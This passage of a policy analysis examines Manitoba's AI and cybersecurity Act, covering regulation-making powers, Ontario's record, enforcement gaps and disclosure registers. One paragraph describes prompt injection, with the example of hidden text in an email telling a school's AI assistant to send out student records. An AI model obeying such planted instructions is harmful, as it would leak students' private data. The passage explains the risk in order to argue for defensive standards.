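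Public ownership of data centres would go further than the Act. Seth (2026), in *Manitoba needs clean, publicly owned data centres*, agreed with Kinew's refusal but did not want the province to reject digital infrastructure altogether. Wilson and Chernomas (2026), in *Canadian AI*, argued that investors are driving the growth of data centres in Canada and that there is no plan guided by the public interest. They reported that current proposals would need more than 20 gigawatts of power, roughly 25 times what the federal government expects known "sovereign" AI projects to reach by 2030.

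A public data centre would let the province decide where to keep its files and who could use its computers. But the province would still need chips, and usually AI models, from private companies. It could reduce this dependence by running models released for anyone to download, since a company could not later switch off the province's copy. It would then need staff to maintain them.

### Manitoba's other laws on AI

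The government can reply that Bill 51 was never meant to deal with every problem AI causes. Manitoba has several other laws that concern AI or the data centres it runs in:

| Law | What it does | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill 49, on pricing | Restricts the use of personal data and algorithms to set a price for an individual consumer without consent | In force since 1 July |
| Bill 39, on electricity | Imposes a levy on power for cryptocurrency operations and large data centres | Passed, but apparently not in force |
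| Bill 38, on schools | Recognizes AI as a possible means of bullying and requires school codes of conduct to address its appropriate use | Passed; start date of the AI rules unclear |
| Law on intimate images | Covers the distribution of fake intimate images, under a 2024 amendment | Already enacted when Bill 51 was introduced |

The levy comes closest to addressing the Eco-Network's concerns. According to the explanatory note in the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's text of Bill 39, it equals 100% of what the customer pays for power, which would double the bill, unless a regulation sets another rate. But data centres would pay it only if they exceed five megawatts, and in April Adrien Sala, the minister responsible for Manitoba Hydro, told the committee that the province had none that large. The money would therefore come almost entirely from cryptocurrency operations at first, and some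 of their owners told the committee that the levy would put them out of business.

The levy was not in force on 17 August, and the Manitoba Law Library's updates to 24 November do not show that it has started since. In October the government introduced Bill 55, which would return the revenue to residential customers. mySteinbach's *Province introduces legislation to strengthen Manitoba Hydro and improve financial accountability* reported that each household was expected to save about $50 a year. The library's updates list the bill's introduction but not its passage.

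A levy gives companies a reason to use less power, but it does not require them to limit noise or protect groundwater. It also applies only to power from Manitoba Hydro. A data centre that ran mostly on its own gas turbines, as the developers of the rejected project had planned, would avoid much of the levy while producing more greenhouse gases.

Bill 49 is a good example of the firmer drafting that Fast wanted. Torys explains that repeat corporate offenders can be fined up to $1 million and that consumers can sue. But the law protects people as consumers, so it would not help someone if a city's software unfairly ranked their housing application.

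The law on intimate images is similarly narrow. It deals with a serious harm that AI has made easier to inflict, but has little to do with how public bodies use AI to deliver services. In spring 2026, MLAs considered further changes to that law in Bill 2, which reached third reading by early May.

Bill 38 applies to schools, which are public bodies. The part that took effect on 1 October probably deals with the school boards' association, and the AI rules may have taken effect at royal assent. According to the Manitoba Law Library's summary (2026), the bill as introduced also made codes of conduct apply to students but no longer to staff. MLAs later amended the bill, but if that provision survived, the codes will cover students who write essays with AI but not teachers who use AI to mark them. Rules for teachers would have to come from the school division or from a regulation under the Act.

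## Whether the detailed rules should be left to cabinet

The municipalities, the school boards and Manitoba Eco-Network want different things from the Act, but cabinet and the minister will decide, without a vote in the Assembly, how much each of them gets. Ontario has had a very similar law in force since January 2025, so its record is the best available evidence of how this might turn out. Québec and Alberta have written some duties about automated systems into their statutes.

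### Who makes which rules

Under section 10 of the Act, cabinet makes most of the regulations on AI and cybersecurity. The minister alone sets technical standards and names the bodies that must meet them.

The Act does not define "technical standard", so it is unclear where the minister's power ends. Suppose the government wants hospitals to test diagnostic software on 500 of their own past cases before relying on it. This requirement could count as a step to manage risk, which is up to cabinet, or as a technical standard, which the minister could set without asking any other minister.

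The split has an odd result in cybersecurity, where the minister can impose a new standard on every university without cabinet's approval but needs that approval to issue a directive to one of them. Perhaps the drafters thought singling out one institution was more likely to be unfair.

The associations want cabinet to use its power to treat bodies differently for small towns and school divisions, but that power also covers government departments. Ministers will therefore decide how strictly to regulate the departments they run. Moroz said that government should set an example, but the Act would allow cabinet to regulate every school division without regulating any department.

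### Standards that change by themselves

Section 10(5) lets both cabinet and the minister adopt all or part of an outside standard, including another government's. For example, they could probably adopt parts of Ontario's cybersecurity rules or of the federal directive on automated decisions.

Section 10(6) allows a regulation to adopt a standard "as amended from time to time". Suppose the minister adopts a 2027 industry standard that requires passwords of at least 12 characters, and the organization that wrote it later raises the minimum to 16. If the regulation includes future amendments, every town it names has to follow the new minimum. If it adopts only the 2027 edition, the minimum stays at 12 until the minister makes another regulation.

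The public would have no right to comment on such amendments, and a town clerk might not hear about them. Some organizations also charge for copies of their standards, and the Act does not require the minister to choose a free one. The minister could reduce these problems by adding a grace period, since section 10(6) also allows changes to whatever the regulation adopts.

### What the duty to consult guarantees

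The minister must consult the public on a proposed regulation, but the Act does not require the minister to publish a draft, allow a minimum number of days for comments or explain how the comments were handled.

Sessions like those in August, apparently held without a draft, might not be enough. The duty concerns "any regulation proposed to be made", which suggests that people need a particular proposal to respond to. But a one-page summary might count as a proposal.

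Public comments are much more useful when people have a draft to respond to. Ontario's Act does not require consultation, but the government published two draft regulations and took comments until 9 February 2026, according to the law firm Blakes (2026). The province's public school boards replied in OPSBA's *Proposed Regulatory Requirements under the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* (2026). They supported the cybersecurity rules but noted that each board would have to appoint a main contact and an alternate, although many boards had no chief information officer or IT manager. They also asked whether the province would pay for the extra work. The boards would have found it hard to raise such specific concerns at a general meeting about AI.

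Consultation does not oblige a government to change its mind. Ontario made the regulation 31 days after comments closed, and it still requires both contacts, who must be senior managers with authority over cybersecurity decisions.

Manitoba's minister can also skip consultation in circumstances that "the minister considers to be of an urgent nature". This is reasonable if attackers have found a flaw in a program that every hospital uses and the minister needs a new standard by the next morning. But the Act does not require the minister to consult afterwards, and an urgent regulation does not expire, so it could stay in place for years without anyone outside government having had a chance to comment on it.

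### The report after three years

The report on each regulation's effectiveness provides a later check. Section 10(8) requires the minister to "arrange for" the report within three years. MLT Aikins takes this to mean that the evaluation must happen by then, which is probably what the drafters intended. But the deadline applies to arranging the report, so a minister might comply by hiring a consultant in the last week.

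The Act does not specify who writes the report, so the department could evaluate its own rules. It also requires only one report on each regulation. A rule on chatbots that worked well in its third year could be useless by its eighth, and the Act would not require another review.

Section 10(9) gives the minister 15 sitting days after receiving the report to table it, which means formally presenting it to the Assembly. Because only sitting days count, MLAs might not see a report that arrives in June until the fall. They can then question the minister about it, but the Act does not require a debate or a government response.

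Still, this is more than Ontario requires. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) imposes no duty to review regulations.

### What Ontario did with similar powers

Manitoba's Act follows Ontario's closely. The definitions of AI and cybersecurity are almost identical, and so are many of the powers to make regulations.

The arguments for the two laws were also similar. Todd McCarthy, the minister who introduced Ontario's bill in May 2024, told a committee that November that it was designed to be "nimble and dynamic", according to the transcript in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). He also said people needed digital protections immediately.

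The bill received royal assent on 25 November 2024, as the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Gazette Volume 157 Issue 49* (2024) records. Cabinet brought sections 1 to 16, which contain all the powers and duties, into force on 29 January 2025 through the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). These included the sections on AI, which required nothing of anyone because no regulation named the bodies they applied to.

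The first regulations took effect on 1 July 2026. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) covers cybersecurity at colleges, universities, school boards, children's aid societies and many public hospitals. Each of them must:

- appoint the main contact and the alternate
- assess its own cybersecurity within a year, and then at least every two years
- send the province a summary of each assessment, including an overall score and areas for improvement
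- report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it.

An incident is critical if, for example, it seriously disrupts public services, endangers public safety or takes significant effort to recover from. The 72 hours start when the organization confirms the incident, so a hospital that takes a week to confirm an attack could report it ten days after it happened.

The regulation does not cover municipalities. To show why Ontario needed the bill, McCarthy had described attacks on five hospitals, the Toronto Public Library, the Toronto Zoo and the City of Hamilton. Starting with some sectors may be sensible, but people who supported the bill because of those attacks could not have known that the first rules would leave out the library, the zoo and the city.

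The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) applies only to school boards. When a board gives a student's personal information to a software company, it must tell the parents which information it will share, why, and with whom. Students aged 16 or 17 receive the notice themselves. A board that bought an AI tutor would have to give this notice if the tutor's supplier received students' information, but the notice would not have to mention AI.

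Ontario still seems to have no regulation on AI itself. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry dated 9 September, still described the Act's expected benefits as depending on whether the government approves regulations. Ministries and provincial agencies do have AI rules under a separate directive, described on the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. School boards and hospitals can use the directive's principles as guidance.

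### How long Ontario's regulations took

Fillmore Riley puts the wait from royal assent to Ontario's first regulations at roughly 16 months, shorter than the 18 to 24 months MLT Aikins gives.

The official dates support Fillmore Riley. Ontario filed both regulations on 23 March 2026, two days short of 16 months after royal assent. They took effect just over 19 months after assent, which is within MLT Aikins' range, but that figure includes the wait between filing and taking effect.

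The table applies Ontario's intervals to Manitoba, counting from royal assent on 1 June 2026. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

| Step | Ontario's date | Time after royal assent | Same interval in Manitoba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in force | 29 January 2025 | About 2 months | Early August 2026 |
| First regulations filed | 23 March 2026 | Just under 16 months | Late September 2027 |
| First regulations in force | 1 July 2026 | Just over 19 months | Early January 2028 |
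| First AI regulation | None by 9 September 2026 | More than 21 months | After mid-March 2028 |

Manitoba has already missed the first of these dates. It could still make regulations sooner than Ontario did, because it can borrow Ontario's text and has already held public sessions. But Manitoba's next scheduled election is in early October 2027, so on Ontario's timetable, the government would file its first regulations in the last days of the campaign. If it waited until after the vote, a different cabinet might write them. That cabinet would hold the same powers under section 10 and would not be bound by what Moroz told MLAs about how he meant to use them.

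The last row matters most for the Act's AI duties. Ontario has not written any rules for AI under its own Act, so its first regulations are little evidence of how quickly a province can write them.

### What Ontario's privacy commissioner wanted in the law

Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, is an independent officer of the province's legislature. In June 2024, while Bill 194 was still before the legislature, she argued that it left too much to regulations. Her *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) accepted that some flexibility made sense for a fast-changing technology, but she wanted the statute to set out the principles and leave the technical details to regulations.

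Ontario's legislature did not adopt the requests in the table below. Manitoba's later Act meets some of them.

| What the commissioner asked for | Ontario's Act | Manitoba's Act |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose clause with guiding principles | No purpose clause | A short clause that mentions transparency and accountability |
| Public consultation on regulations | Not required | Required unless urgent |
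| Publication of the minister's directives | Not required | Required |
| Principles that AI systems must meet, such as safety and reliability | None | None |
| A list of banned AI uses | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| Compulsory elements in every cybersecurity program | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |

Unlike Ontario's act, Manitoba's also lists bias testing and impact assessments among the things a regulation may require. But Ontario's AI duties can apply to a public body that uses "or intend[s] to use" a system, while Manitoba's section 4 mentions only a body that uses one. Ontario's wording would therefore more clearly let cabinet require a hospital to assess software before buying it, though Manitoba's cabinet could probably rely on its powers over procurement to do the same.

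Kosseim's argument is most convincing on banned uses. The submission cited the European Union's AI law, which bans practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet. Technology may change how a government could do these things, but it is unlikely to make them acceptable. The legislature could have banned a few such uses and let cabinet add more.

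Kosseim also warned that the federal government had tried a similar approach in its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government changed its approach after critics objected to how much the bill left to regulations, but the bill never passed.

The commissioner's office has not changed its view since Ontario's bill became law. In December 2024, Kosseim was still criticizing the law's lack of transparency and independent oversight, according to *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024). In April 2026, Christopher Parsons, the office's director of research and technology, called the law "no more than an empty shell", though he considered it a laudable effort, according to *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026).

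One risk Parsons described, prompt injection, supports the case for regulations. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an email to a school might contain hidden text that tells the school's AI assistant to send back student records. Defences against this are likely to keep changing, so they belong in a technical standard rather than a statute. But more than 16 months after royal assent, Ontario had not used its flexibility to deal with this or any other AI risk.

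### Duties written into statutes

If a computer program refused someone's application for income support, Manitoba's Act would not require the government to tell the applicant about the program unless a regulation required it. In Québec and Alberta, the statute itself requires some notice.

Québec overhauled its privacy rules in 2021 through a statute known as Law 25. Among other changes, it added section 65.2 to the province's public-sector access law. The section applies when a public body uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The body must tell the person this by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain:

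- what personal information it used
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it
- the person's right to have that information corrected.

The person must also have a chance to present their views to an employee who can review the decision.

A firm rule on AI does not have to go out of date quickly. Québec passed section 65.2 more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and its wording covers language models too.

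However, the word "exclusively" weakens section 65.2. If a caseworker glances at the program's recommendation and clicks "refuse", the government can argue that a person made the decision and that the section does not apply. Québec would need to amend the statute to fix this. Manitoba's cabinet could write a regulation that covers recommendations from the start, and could amend it if public bodies found a way around it.

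Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act, passed in December 2024, covers more uses of AI but gives people less information. When a public body collects personal information directly from someone, it must tell them if it intends to put the information into an automated system to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. This rule would cover the program that advises the caseworker. But the applicant might learn about the program only from a sentence on the application form, weeks before the decision, and the notice does not have to explain how the system works.

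Writing duties into a statute does not always make them apply sooner. Alberta's took effect in June 2025, after about six months, but Québec's took effect in September 2023, two years after the law passed, which is longer than the 19 months Ontario's public bodies waited for their cybersecurity rules. During those two years, though, Québec's public bodies knew what they would have to do and when, while a Manitoba hospital buying software now does not know what its duties will be or when they will apply.

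Neither province put every rule about AI into a statute, and Manitoba did not have to either. Bill 51 could have required public bodies to tell people when an AI system had made or recommended a decision about them, let cabinet make exceptions for cases such as fraud investigations, and left everything else to regulations.

### Flexibility and scrutiny

Technical details, such as how many test cases a hospital needs, clearly belong in regulations. But little in Ontario's cybersecurity regulation depends on fast-changing technology. It requires organizations to appoint a contact, assess security every two years and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the legislature could have put those duties in the statute in 2024. The method of assessment is more likely to change, and the regulation leaves that to industry standards or to best practices that the ministry's chief information security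 officer endorses.

It is harder to say how much delay a framework law causes. Officials have to work out the details at some point, and if Ontario had done so first, it might not have passed its bill until 2026. A framework can at least give officials a firm legal basis to work from. The OECD's entry on Ontario likewise describes enabling legislation as a durable foundation that lets a government refine the requirements as risks change.

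Passing the framework could remove the pressure to finish the regulations. The same entry measures progress by the enactment of the law, consultations and the development of regulations. A government could pass the law and hold consultations while hospitals and schools carried on as before. After Ontario's bill passed, the commissioner's office had to keep asking for "meaningful and enforceable" regulations, in the words of Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps*.

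Critics may also expect too much of legislatures. Manitoba's MLAs asked eleven questions about Bill 51 at second reading and none about individual clauses in committee. Ontario's bill became law 11 days after committee hearings began on 14 November 2024. Chris Glover, an opposition member, complained at the hearings that the government had spent the summer holding private consultations and had invited only its own party. McCarthy replied that officials had consulted widely for years, including with the privacy commissioner. Two months of public comment on a published draft could well catch more mistakes than either legislature did.

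However, MLAs can propose an amendment and force a public vote on it, whereas someone who comments on a draft regulation can only hope that ministers read the comment. Guenter's objection that regulations never come before the Assembly is therefore serious, even though MLAs did little with the chance they had.

On balance, Manitoba was right to leave technical standards, timetables and the choice of bodies to regulations, but it should not have left everything else to them. The Act could have included a basic duty to notify people, a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a short list of banned uses while reducing the government's flexibility very little.

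### What evidence would help each side

The government's case would be much stronger if cabinet made an AI regulation by late September 2027, which would match the time Ontario took to make its first rules of any kind. It would be stronger still if cabinet later amended that regulation in response to a new kind of AI system, and did so in less than the eleven weeks Bill 51 took to become law. Quick amendment is the main advantage a framework law is supposed to have, and Ontario has not yet tested it on AI.

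The critics would have the stronger argument if there were still no AI regulation in June 2028, two years after royal assent, since Québec's duty was in force two years after its own law received assent. Regulations that went unchanged for years would also support the critics, because rules that stable could have been written into the statute. Frequent use of the exception for urgent cases would count against the government, as would a first regulation that covered towns and schools but not the government's own departments.

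Evidence from Québec could support either side. If its public bodies report very few decisions as fully automated but rely heavily on software recommendations, the fixed wording of section 65.2 is probably letting them avoid the duty, and a rule that cabinet could change quickly would have an advantage. If many people there receive explanations and get wrong decisions corrected, it will be harder to argue that Manitoba had to wait for regulations before giving its residents the same right.

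## What happens if a public body does not comply

The Act sets no penalty for breaking cabinet's rules on AI, even if those rules are strict. Law firms that advise public bodies expect the pressure to comply to come from contracts, audits and bad publicity instead. In April, before Bill 51 passed, Fast, of Manitoba Eco-Network, said it was unclear how the bill would make the use of AI accountable, partly because it lacked enforcement mechanisms.

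### No fines and no inspectors

According to Taylor McCaffrey, the Act does not provide for fines, imprisonment, personal liability for directors or officers, or any inspection process. Cabinet may not be able to add penalties later. MLT Aikins points out that the powers to make regulations do not expressly cover offences or monetary penalties. Cabinet has a general power over other matters relating to AI, but courts usually expect a legislature to be clear when it lets ministers create punishments. A town could therefore challenge a fine that existed only in a regulation.

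The Act also gives nobody the job of checking whether public bodies comply. No inspector can demand to see a hospital's accountability framework, and a patient who thinks the hospital is ignoring its framework cannot complain to anyone under the Act. A regulation could require the hospital to tell patients how to ask about its use of AI, but a hospital employee would answer them. In April, Moroz did not rule out an independent overseer.

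Businesses face much stronger enforcement under Bill 49, the pricing law that received assent the same night. According to Torys, the province's Consumer Protection Office can investigate and prosecute a company that breaks the law, and directors and officers who authorize a violation can be personally liable.

The duties in the Act are still legally binding, because "must" is imperative under the Government of Manitoba's *The Interpretation Act* (2000), which sets general rules for reading the province's statutes. If a regulation required a town to publish a list of its AI systems and the town refused, a judge could probably declare that it had broken the law or order it to publish. But someone would have to take the town to court first, and few residents would pay a lawyer to do that.

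### A general offence in another law

*The Provincial Offences Act* (Government of Manitoba, 2013), which the law firms' guides do not mention, may provide a penalty. Under the version that stood in February 2023, anyone who fails to do something that a Manitoba statute or regulation requires commits an offence. The maximum fine is $5,000 unless another Act sets a different one.

Nothing in the AI Act excludes this general offence, so it could apply to a municipality that ignored a regulation. Prosecuting a government department would be harder. Under the Interpretation Act, a statute binds the Crown, the legal embodiment of the government, only if it expressly states that it does. The AI Act has no such statement, but it lists "the government" among the bodies it can cover. Its duties therefore probably apply to departments, since the listing would otherwise be pointless, but the listing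 is a weaker basis for convicting a department of an offence.

Prosecution of any public body seems unlikely. It would have to start within a year of the offence, or of its last occurrence if the offence continued. A resident who learned after eighteen months that nobody had reviewed a decision might be too late. Private citizens can start a prosecution by swearing a statement before a justice, but the Attorney General, who is a member of the cabinet that makes most of the AI rules, can usually take over such a case and end it.

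A fine may also be the wrong penalty. If a school division paid $5,000 for failing to test its software for bias, the money would come out of its budget for pupils and go to the province, which supplied much of that budget.

### Decisions that stand despite a breach

Under section 3(4) of the Act, a public body's failure to comply "does not affect the validity of any policy, Act, regulation, directive, instrument or decision". This also applies to breaches of the regulations, because references to the Act include its regulations.

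Some protection of this kind is reasonable. Suppose a health authority has to update its accountability framework every January but forgets until March, and its AI system helps to schedule 9,000 appointments in those two months. Without section 3(4), someone could argue that all 9,000 were unlawful, including those that suited the patients.

But the wording covers both late paperwork and failures that affect the decision. If a regulation required a person to check every refusal of a benefit, and an office sent out refusals unchecked, section 3(4) would protect those refusals just as it protects the appointments. The legislature could have limited the protection to failures that made no difference to the outcome.

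Section 3(4) may also weaken the minister's duty to consult the public, because its list includes regulations. If the minister made a regulation without consulting anyone and without any urgent reason, a town might ask a court to strike it down. The government could reply that skipping the consultation was a failure to comply with the Act, which does not affect a regulation's validity. A court might still decide that the power to make regulations depends on consulting first, but the wording of section 3(4) would support the government.

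The section does not prevent a person from challenging a refusal that was unfair or unreasonable for some other reason. Fillmore Riley thinks a breach of the Act could serve as evidence in such a case, depending on the circumstances. The firm also notes that the Act creates no cause of action, so a person could not sue for compensation just because a public body had broken it.

### When another law conflicts with the Act

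Under section 3(3), if the Act conflicts with any other enactment, the other enactment prevails. The Interpretation Act defines "enactment" to include regulations as well as statutes. A regulation that one minister makes under an unrelated law can therefore override the AI Act, which the Assembly passed.

For example, cabinet might require every benefits program to publish the main factors its software considers. If a regulation under another law required one program to keep its fraud checks secret, the secrecy rule would take precedence. Municipal by-laws probably do not count as enactments for this purpose, so a town council could not use one to exempt itself from the Act.

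The rule can also protect privacy. If a regulation under the Act required a school division to publish records of how well its software predicted which students would drop out, and privacy law prohibited releasing details that identified a student, privacy law would prevail. Courts tend to find a conflict only when a body cannot obey both laws, so a school division that could publish the results without identifying anyone would still have to do so.

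### Fair and reasonable decisions

Fillmore Riley explains that public officials must already act fairly and be able to justify their decisions, whether or not they use AI to help make them. Someone who thinks an official failed to do so can ask a judge to review the decision.

On judicial review, the judge mainly considers whether the procedure was fair and the decision was reasonable, and does not normally make the decision again. Since the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 ruling in *Vavilov*, reasonableness has depended heavily on the reasons the official gave, which must make sense and address the main points the person raised. If they do not, the judge will usually send the case back for a new decision.

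Using AI is not enough to make a decision unlawful. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 immigration case, the applicant objected that officials had used Chinook, software that helps them process applications. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and it reviewed whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of the software's role. The ruling does not bind Manitoba's courts, but it suggests that a person challenging a decision has to show what was wrong with the decision itself. It does not settle how a court would treat a decision that no official made.

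### Privacy law and the Ombudsman

Manitoba's two privacy statutes cover the information that goes into an AI system. Outside health care, the main one is the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA). Under the Government of Manitoba's 2022 version of FIPPA, a public body can collect only as much personal information as it reasonably needs. It can use the information for the original purpose or a consistent one, with the person's consent, or for many other listed purposes, including collecting taxes. A town could not simply feed ten years of recreation registrations into software that predicts how residents will vote, but it might be allowed to use them to look for unpaid taxes.

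FIPPA also requires a public body to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate and complete before using it to make a decision that directly affects someone. This duty clearly covers a wrong income figure, and it may also cover a score that software calculates from correct figures.

The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Ewert* supports the broader reading. The federal prison service had used psychological and statistical tests to assess Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, without adequately checking that they worked for Indigenous people. A federal statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. The Court treated the test results as information and declared that the service had breached this duty. A Manitoba judge could reason the same way about a score from an AI system, although the tests in *Ewert*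 were not AI and the case concerned a different statute.

People can complain to the Ombudsman about how a public body handles their information. The Ombudsman investigates and makes recommendations. If the body refuses to act, misses the deadline or fails to respond, the Ombudsman can ask the Manitoba Information and Privacy Adjudicator, another independent officer, to review the matter and make an order. Sherri Walsh became adjudicator on 1 May 2026, three months after the previous adjudicator's term ended, according to the adjudicator's office.

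The Ombudsman might also be able to investigate a breach of the AI Act itself. The Ombudsman Act (Government of Manitoba, 2018 version) allows investigations into how government departments, agencies and municipalities handle "a matter of administration", either after a complaint or on the Ombudsman's own initiative. Manitoba Ombudsman (2022) explained in slides for lawyers that this could include a failure to fulfil a statutory obligation. That would give residents the complaint route that the AI Act lacks, but the adjudicator's power to make orders comes from the two privacy statutes and would not extend to breaches of the AI Act.

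The Manitoba Ombudsman does not seem to have commented publicly on the Act. In the office's *2024-25 Annual Report*, which predates Bill 51, Ombudsman Jill Perron wrote more generally that public bodies adopting new technologies should consider privacy impacts and safeguards.

### Human rights law

The Human Rights Code, Manitoba's law against discrimination, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Fillmore Riley notes that people can already use the Code to challenge biased AI results that affect their benefits, housing, jobs or services. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If hiring software ranked applicants lower for gaps in their work history, it could disadvantage people who had missed work because of a disability, even if nobody had designed it to consider disability.

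Evidence is hard to get because a rejected applicant sees only their own result and cannot tell how the software treated everyone else. The Act could help a lot if a regulation required the employer to test for bias and keep the results. Those records could show whether the software rejected disabled applicants more often than others, though the applicant would still need a way to obtain them.

### A benefit refused by a score

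Suppose a woman in Brandon applies to a provincial program that helps people pay their rent. An AI system scores every application from 0 to 100, and the program refuses anyone who scores below 50. She scores 38 because the system wrongly counted the $4,000 from selling her car as monthly income. She attached a note explaining the payment, but no employee looked at her application. The program emails her a refusal stating only that she does not meet its criteria.

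Today, she would first have to find out what had happened. When a public body collects information directly from someone, FIPPA requires it to explain why it is collecting the information, under what legal authority, and who can answer questions. FIPPA does not require the program to tell her that software will score the application. She could ask for her file, which should contain the score and the wrong income figure, but she may have trouble getting it. In October 2026, the Ombudsman published an investigation into a complaint about how Manitoba Housing and Renewal Corporation had handled a request for records related to the Canada-Manitoba Housing Benefit, a real rent program.

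Once she had the file, she could ask the program to correct the income figure. It would normally have 30 days to make the correction or explain why it refused, and she could complain to the Ombudsman about a refusal. She could also complain that it had not taken reasonable steps to check the figure before using it. But correcting a record does not automatically reverse a decision based on it.

If the program had an appeal process, she would usually have to use it before going to court. Her case in court would then be fairly strong. Nobody had considered her note, so she had not really had a chance to be heard, and the refusal did not explain why the $4,000 counted as income. If the program's rules required a particular official to make the decision, she could also argue that the official had never made it. *Haghshenas* would not help the government much, because an officer made the decision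 in that case. But if she won, she would probably get a new decision rather than the benefit itself, and she might have lost the apartment by then.

The Human Rights Code would be less useful, because mistaking a car sale for income is discrimination only if the error disproportionately affects a group the Code protects.

Suppose the Act is in force and cabinet has made a regulation for programs like this one. Each refusal must mention the AI system, and an employee must review the application and sign a record of the review before the refusal goes out. If the program complies, the employee may well read the note and fix the mistake the same day. A correction like that, with no need for a court, is the most valuable thing the Act could do for the applicant. It depends on the employee catching the error, which people reviewing software decisions do not always do.

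If the program ignored the regulation, section 3(4) would prevent her from arguing that the refusal was invalid because nobody had reviewed it. She could still argue that the refusal was unfair, as she can today, and the missing signature would help her prove that nobody had read her note. The government might object that she was trying to get around section 3(4), but a judge should probably reject this, because ignoring her note would have been unfair even if the Act had never passed.

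Section 3(4) would weaken a person's position more where a regulation went further than existing law. Suppose a regulation required the reviewer to have special training in the software, but the program used an untrained employee, who read the applicant's note and wrote a sensible explanation for still refusing her. The procedure would probably be fair by ordinary standards, so she could complain only about the lack of training, and that could not overturn the refusal. Individuals would therefore find the Act's new protections the hardest to enforce.

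### Whether contracts, audits and publicity are enough

MLT Aikins expects enforcement to depend on audits, reporting and purchasing conditions. It warns that organizations that do not comply risk damaging their reputations, losing government contracts and facing stricter rules later. Fillmore Riley makes a similar argument and adds that public criticism is most likely when AI has affected someone's benefits, housing or access to a service.

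Contracts should be effective at making suppliers comply. A company that sells the same chatbot to forty towns has a strong reason to provide whatever test results the province requires. But the rent program in Brandon is part of the government, so it has no government contract to lose. If the supplier had built a good screen for reviewing applications but managers had told staff to skip it to save time, the supplier would still have met its contract.

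Publicity can only work if people know about the breach. A journalist can easily notice that a city has not published a required list. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether an employee read an application for help with rent before the refusal went out, and the people most likely to suspect a problem are the applicants who have just been refused.

Audits are the most promising of the three because they can find this kind of failure. An auditor could pull 200 refusals and count how many had a signed review. A regulation could probably require such audits as part of managing risk. But auditors can only recommend changes, and the public may not learn whether anyone acted on the advice, as with Shared Health's plan for cyberattacks.

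These pressures look weak, so the Eco-Network had good reason to worry about enforcement. Fines might not be much more effective, though. The province never used the $5,000 fine it could seek from municipalities that failed to submit audited financial statements. An independent overseer would probably achieve more.

FIPPA gives some idea of how well oversight works. It has a complaint process and an adjudicator who can make orders, but public bodies still break it. In one case, the Ombudsman found that Manitoba Justice had not searched properly for records or justified withholding an agreement. The department missed the deadlines in the law and in the Ombudsman's recommendations, so the case went to the adjudicator in August 2025. In another case, the department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations but did not carry them out in time, and issued a new decision only in March 2026.

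This is a poor record for the department responsible for justice, but the complainants got an independent finding without paying for a lawsuit, and one case reached someone who could order the department to act. Under the AI Act, a person in the same position could at best hope that the Ombudsman would treat the breach as a matter of administration and the public body would accept the Ombudsman's advice.

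The government has a chance to fix this without amending the Act. According to Singh, the consultation it launched in March 2026 was partly about modernizing the province's privacy laws. If the legislature amended FIPPA to require public bodies to explain and review automated decisions, residents could complain to the Ombudsman about a body that did not, and the adjudicator could have power to order it to comply. Section 3(4) would not apply, because it covers only breaches of the AI Act and its directives. Under section 3(3), the FIPPA duty would prevail over any weaker rule cabinet had made.

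## Whether disclosure, impact assessment and human oversight work

Better enforcement of the Act would help people only if the safeguards it requires work. The three main safeguards it names for AI are telling the public about systems, assessing their impact, and having a person oversee them. Canada's federal government and the United Kingdom have tried the first two for several years, and researchers have run experiments on the third.

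### Canada's federal register

An AI register is a public list of the AI systems a government uses. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the first federal register that November and called it an important step in building public trust.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and counted 409 systems from 42 organizations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and only a small share served the public directly.

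Nobody knows how many systems are missing from the register, because there is no complete count to compare it with. The other organizations may use no AI, or they may not have reported their use. The Government of Canada compiled this early version from information it already had, such as answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so it could easily have left out a system that nobody had asked about.

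Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, the immigration software at issue in the *Haghshenas* case, listed by name, though it may appear under another description. The immigration department has said that Chinook does not use AI, which would explain the omission. But people who want to know what software handled their visa application probably don't care whether it meets a definition of AI.

The entries also leave out much of the information an affected person would need. Almost a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the list. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Das and colleagues found that departments across the register rarely described how they trained staff to interpret a system's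 output or recognize its failures.

The register is more useful for studying government as a whole. The researchers added up its entries and found that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems. A similar list in Manitoba would help people who worry, as Nutbean does, about how much public services depend on a few companies.

### The UK's transparency records

Since November 2021, UK public bodies have been able to publish a record of each algorithmic tool on a government website, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Publishing was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments and some other bodies.

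| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| Spring 2026 | 125 |

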